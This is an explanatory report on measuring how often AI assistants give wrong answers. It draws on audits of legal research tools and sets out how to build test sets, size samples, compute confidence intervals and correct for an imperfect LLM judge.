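The first version of the audit didn't include Westlaw's main research tool, because its owner, Thomson Reuters, had refused the researchers access. According to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, and a company spokesperson objected that this wasn't the tool's intended use. Thomson Reuters then granted access. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the tool the company had recommended hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. LexisNexis had already publicized the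 lead it held over Ask Practical Law AI in the first version.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the audit included kinds of questions the company rarely or never sees. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The procedure is good, but the reply doesn't include the questions, the grades or a definition of accuracy.

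Both figures could be right. Suppose Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% of hard questions and 98% of routine ones. If one question in seven was hard, its overall accuracy would be

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\times 42\%+\tfrac{6}{7}\times 98\%=90\%$$

Magesh and colleagues say that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail across all the questions lawyers ask. They chose hard questions because those most need research, and because the vendors had not excluded them from their claims. People at a shop could similarly disagree about how often its returns assistant fails, if some counted every question and others counted only those about faulty sale items.

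Many errors in the audit came to light only after close reading of the cited cases, so the reply's claim that users can usually spot inaccurate answers quickly is less convincing. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) similarly complained that both companies' tools produced reasonable-sounding text that often cited cases for principles the cases don't contain.

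### Later tests of the same vendors

The products have changed since 2024, and the closest later test used different questions and a different task, so its results can't be compared directly with the old figures. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) gave the two companies' tools for comparing state laws 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered yes too often, and half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions it should have found. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other systems.

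The most useful finding for a firm is that the answer key, drawn from a survey that takes government lawyers more than six months to compile, omitted many provisions. The researchers discovered this when they checked the apparent errors of their own tool, STARA, against the statutes. Correcting the key raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers didn't check the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so those tools' scores may also be too low.

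Other legal tools have done better. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 research questions to three smaller legal products and ChatGPT. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that these tools matched or beat human lawyers on accuracy. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the test did not include the market leaders.

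Court records show that errors still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In one case that October, a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. As with the incident databases, these counts don't measure how often errors occur, so a rising count doesn't show that the error rate is rising.

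### Assistants for staff, and resolution rates

Assistants that answer employees' questions are harder for outsiders to study. Bloomberg's pilot supplied real questions from employees, but the citation error rates described earlier measure open models that later answered some of those questions, not the assistant the employees used.

Thomson Reuters's 90% at least measures accuracy, whereas a resolution rate measures only the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff. If a customer believes a wrong refusal and gives up, the conversation counts as resolved. A buyer who sees a resolution rate should ask the vendor how many of the resolved conversations someone checked, and what they found.

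### Why complaints and satisfaction miss errors

People complain only about errors they notice. In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 50,000 answers and 2% are wrong. If one in ten people who receive a wrong answer notices, and one in ten of those complains, the firm receives complaints about 10 of the 1,000 errors. A confident false answer is especially likely to go unnoticed, because nothing in it prompts the customer to check.

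Sometimes the person harmed by an assistant's advice never sees the conversation. If a restaurant owner followed MyCity's advice about tips, the waiters would lose money and the owner would have no reason to complain.

Satisfaction scores have the same weakness. GOV.UK Chat's first testers mostly found it useful, although its accuracy fell short. The agency found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Thomson Reuters reports that its test customers were extremely positive even when they found inaccuracies themselves. A customer may also be happier with a false promise of a refund than with a correct refusal, at least until they discover that the promise was false.

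The surveys are also often small. The agency reports that 73% of app users found GOV.UK Chat useful, which matches 33 of the 45 people who answered that pilot's survey. The 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 84%, and people who gave up on the assistant may have been less likely to answer.

Complaints can't be used to estimate the number of errors, but they are still worth reading because each one may reveal a fault that affects many other customers.

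### Building a test set

A firm needs two sets of questions. The first is a random sample from its logs, with personal details removed, used to measure the error rate in ordinary use. The firm should sample whole conversations rather than single messages, because a message like "what about the blue one?" is unclear without the earlier messages, and a customer who sends 40 messages would otherwise count too heavily. Someone who knows the policy then writes the correct answer to each question before seeing the assistant's answer.

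The second set covers cases that the logs seldom contain. For the coat shop, these would include:

- returns on days 13, 14 and 15, to test the limit
- a sale coat with a broken zip, both when the customer mentions the zip and when the customer doesn't
- a question the policy doesn't answer, such as whether the shop accepts a coat that a tailor has altered
- a question with a false premise, such as "Since I have 30 days, can I come in next week?"

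Firms need to test how their own systems handle questions with false premises, because published results differ. The commercial legal tools in the 2024 audit handled such questions well, but *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports high error rates on them in eight research systems.

The firm should report the two sets separately, or weight them by how common each kind of question is. Suppose 95% of questions are routine and the assistant gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 5% involve an exception and it gets 20% of those wrong. The overall error rate is

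$$0.95\times 1\%+0.05\times 20\%=1.95\%$$

More than half of all errors come from that 5% of questions. A random sample of 300 questions would include only about 15 of them, too few to show the problem clearly.

A company measuring its assistant also has to decide whether to count wrong answers or wrong claims. In one of Das and colleagues' systems, 1.5% of claims lacked support on average, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, because a typical answer made about 18 claims. The share of wrong answers is usually the better measure for customers, since a single false claim about a refund is enough to mislead them.

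The Government Digital Service combines automated scoring, expert review of conversation logs and live monitoring that flags possible problems for people to check. It also avoids fixes aimed at particular questions, because they don't help with other questions. For the same reason, a firm should keep some test questions hidden from the people who adjust the assistant. Otherwise, they can raise the score by correcting the answers to those questions while similar ones still fail.

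### How many answers to check

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean that there are none. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ randomly chosen answers is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a firm checks 300 answers and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, $p$, is about 1%. An assistant that gives 50,000 answers a year could therefore make 500 errors a year and still pass the check. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the firm would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors.

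If the sample does contain errors, the firm should report a range. With 18 wrong answers out of 300, the observed error rate is 6% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8% to 9.3%. That interval is narrow enough to show that the assistant has a problem, but a drop to 5% the next month could be due to chance.

These formulas assume that the graders are always right and that next month's questions resemble this month's. A sample from June may contain few questions about winter coats.

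### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so firms often have a language model grade them. The judge misses some errors and flags some good answers. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity $t$ is the share of right answers it passes. If the true error rate is $p$, the share it flags is

$$q=ps+(1-p)(1-t)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

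$$p=\frac{q+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 6% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. Then

$$p=\frac{0.06+0.97-1}{0.80+0.97-1}=\frac{0.03}{0.77}\approx 3.9\%$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 39 are wrong, and the judge flags 31 of those. It also flags 29 of the 961 correct answers, for a total of 60 flags.

When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the true specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the same 6% would imply an error rate of 1.3%. A firm that estimated specificity from 200 correct answers, of which the judge wrongly flagged 6, couldn't rule out either value.

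A more reliable method is to have people check some of the judge's decisions. Suppose the judge grades 5,000 answers and flags 300. Staff review all 300 and find that 156 are wrong. They also review a random sample of 300 from the 4,700 that passed and find 2 wrong, which suggests the judge missed about 31 errors. The estimated total is 187 errors, or 3.7% of the answers. The number of missed errors is uncertain because it rests on only two cases, and reviewing more of the passed answers would make the estimate more precise.

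### Running the test again

An error rate applies only to the version of the assistant that was tested. The firm should rerun both sets whenever it changes a policy, the model, the instructions or the search, and update the answer key first if the policy has changed. It should also rerun them on a schedule, because a vendor can change a product without notice. Magesh and colleagues saw the legal tools' answers change during their study.

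Using the same questions before and after a change makes the comparison more informative. Suppose a new model corrects 12 of 500 answers but gets 9 wrong that used to be right. The net gain of 3 could easily be chance. But staff should read the 9 new errors before the model reaches customers, because one of them may involve a refund rule that hundreds of people ask about.

Answers can vary between attempts, so the firm should first run each important question several times on the old version to measure the normal variation. If the old version answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, a single failure by the new one is weak evidence that it's worse, but the firm already has an error to fix.
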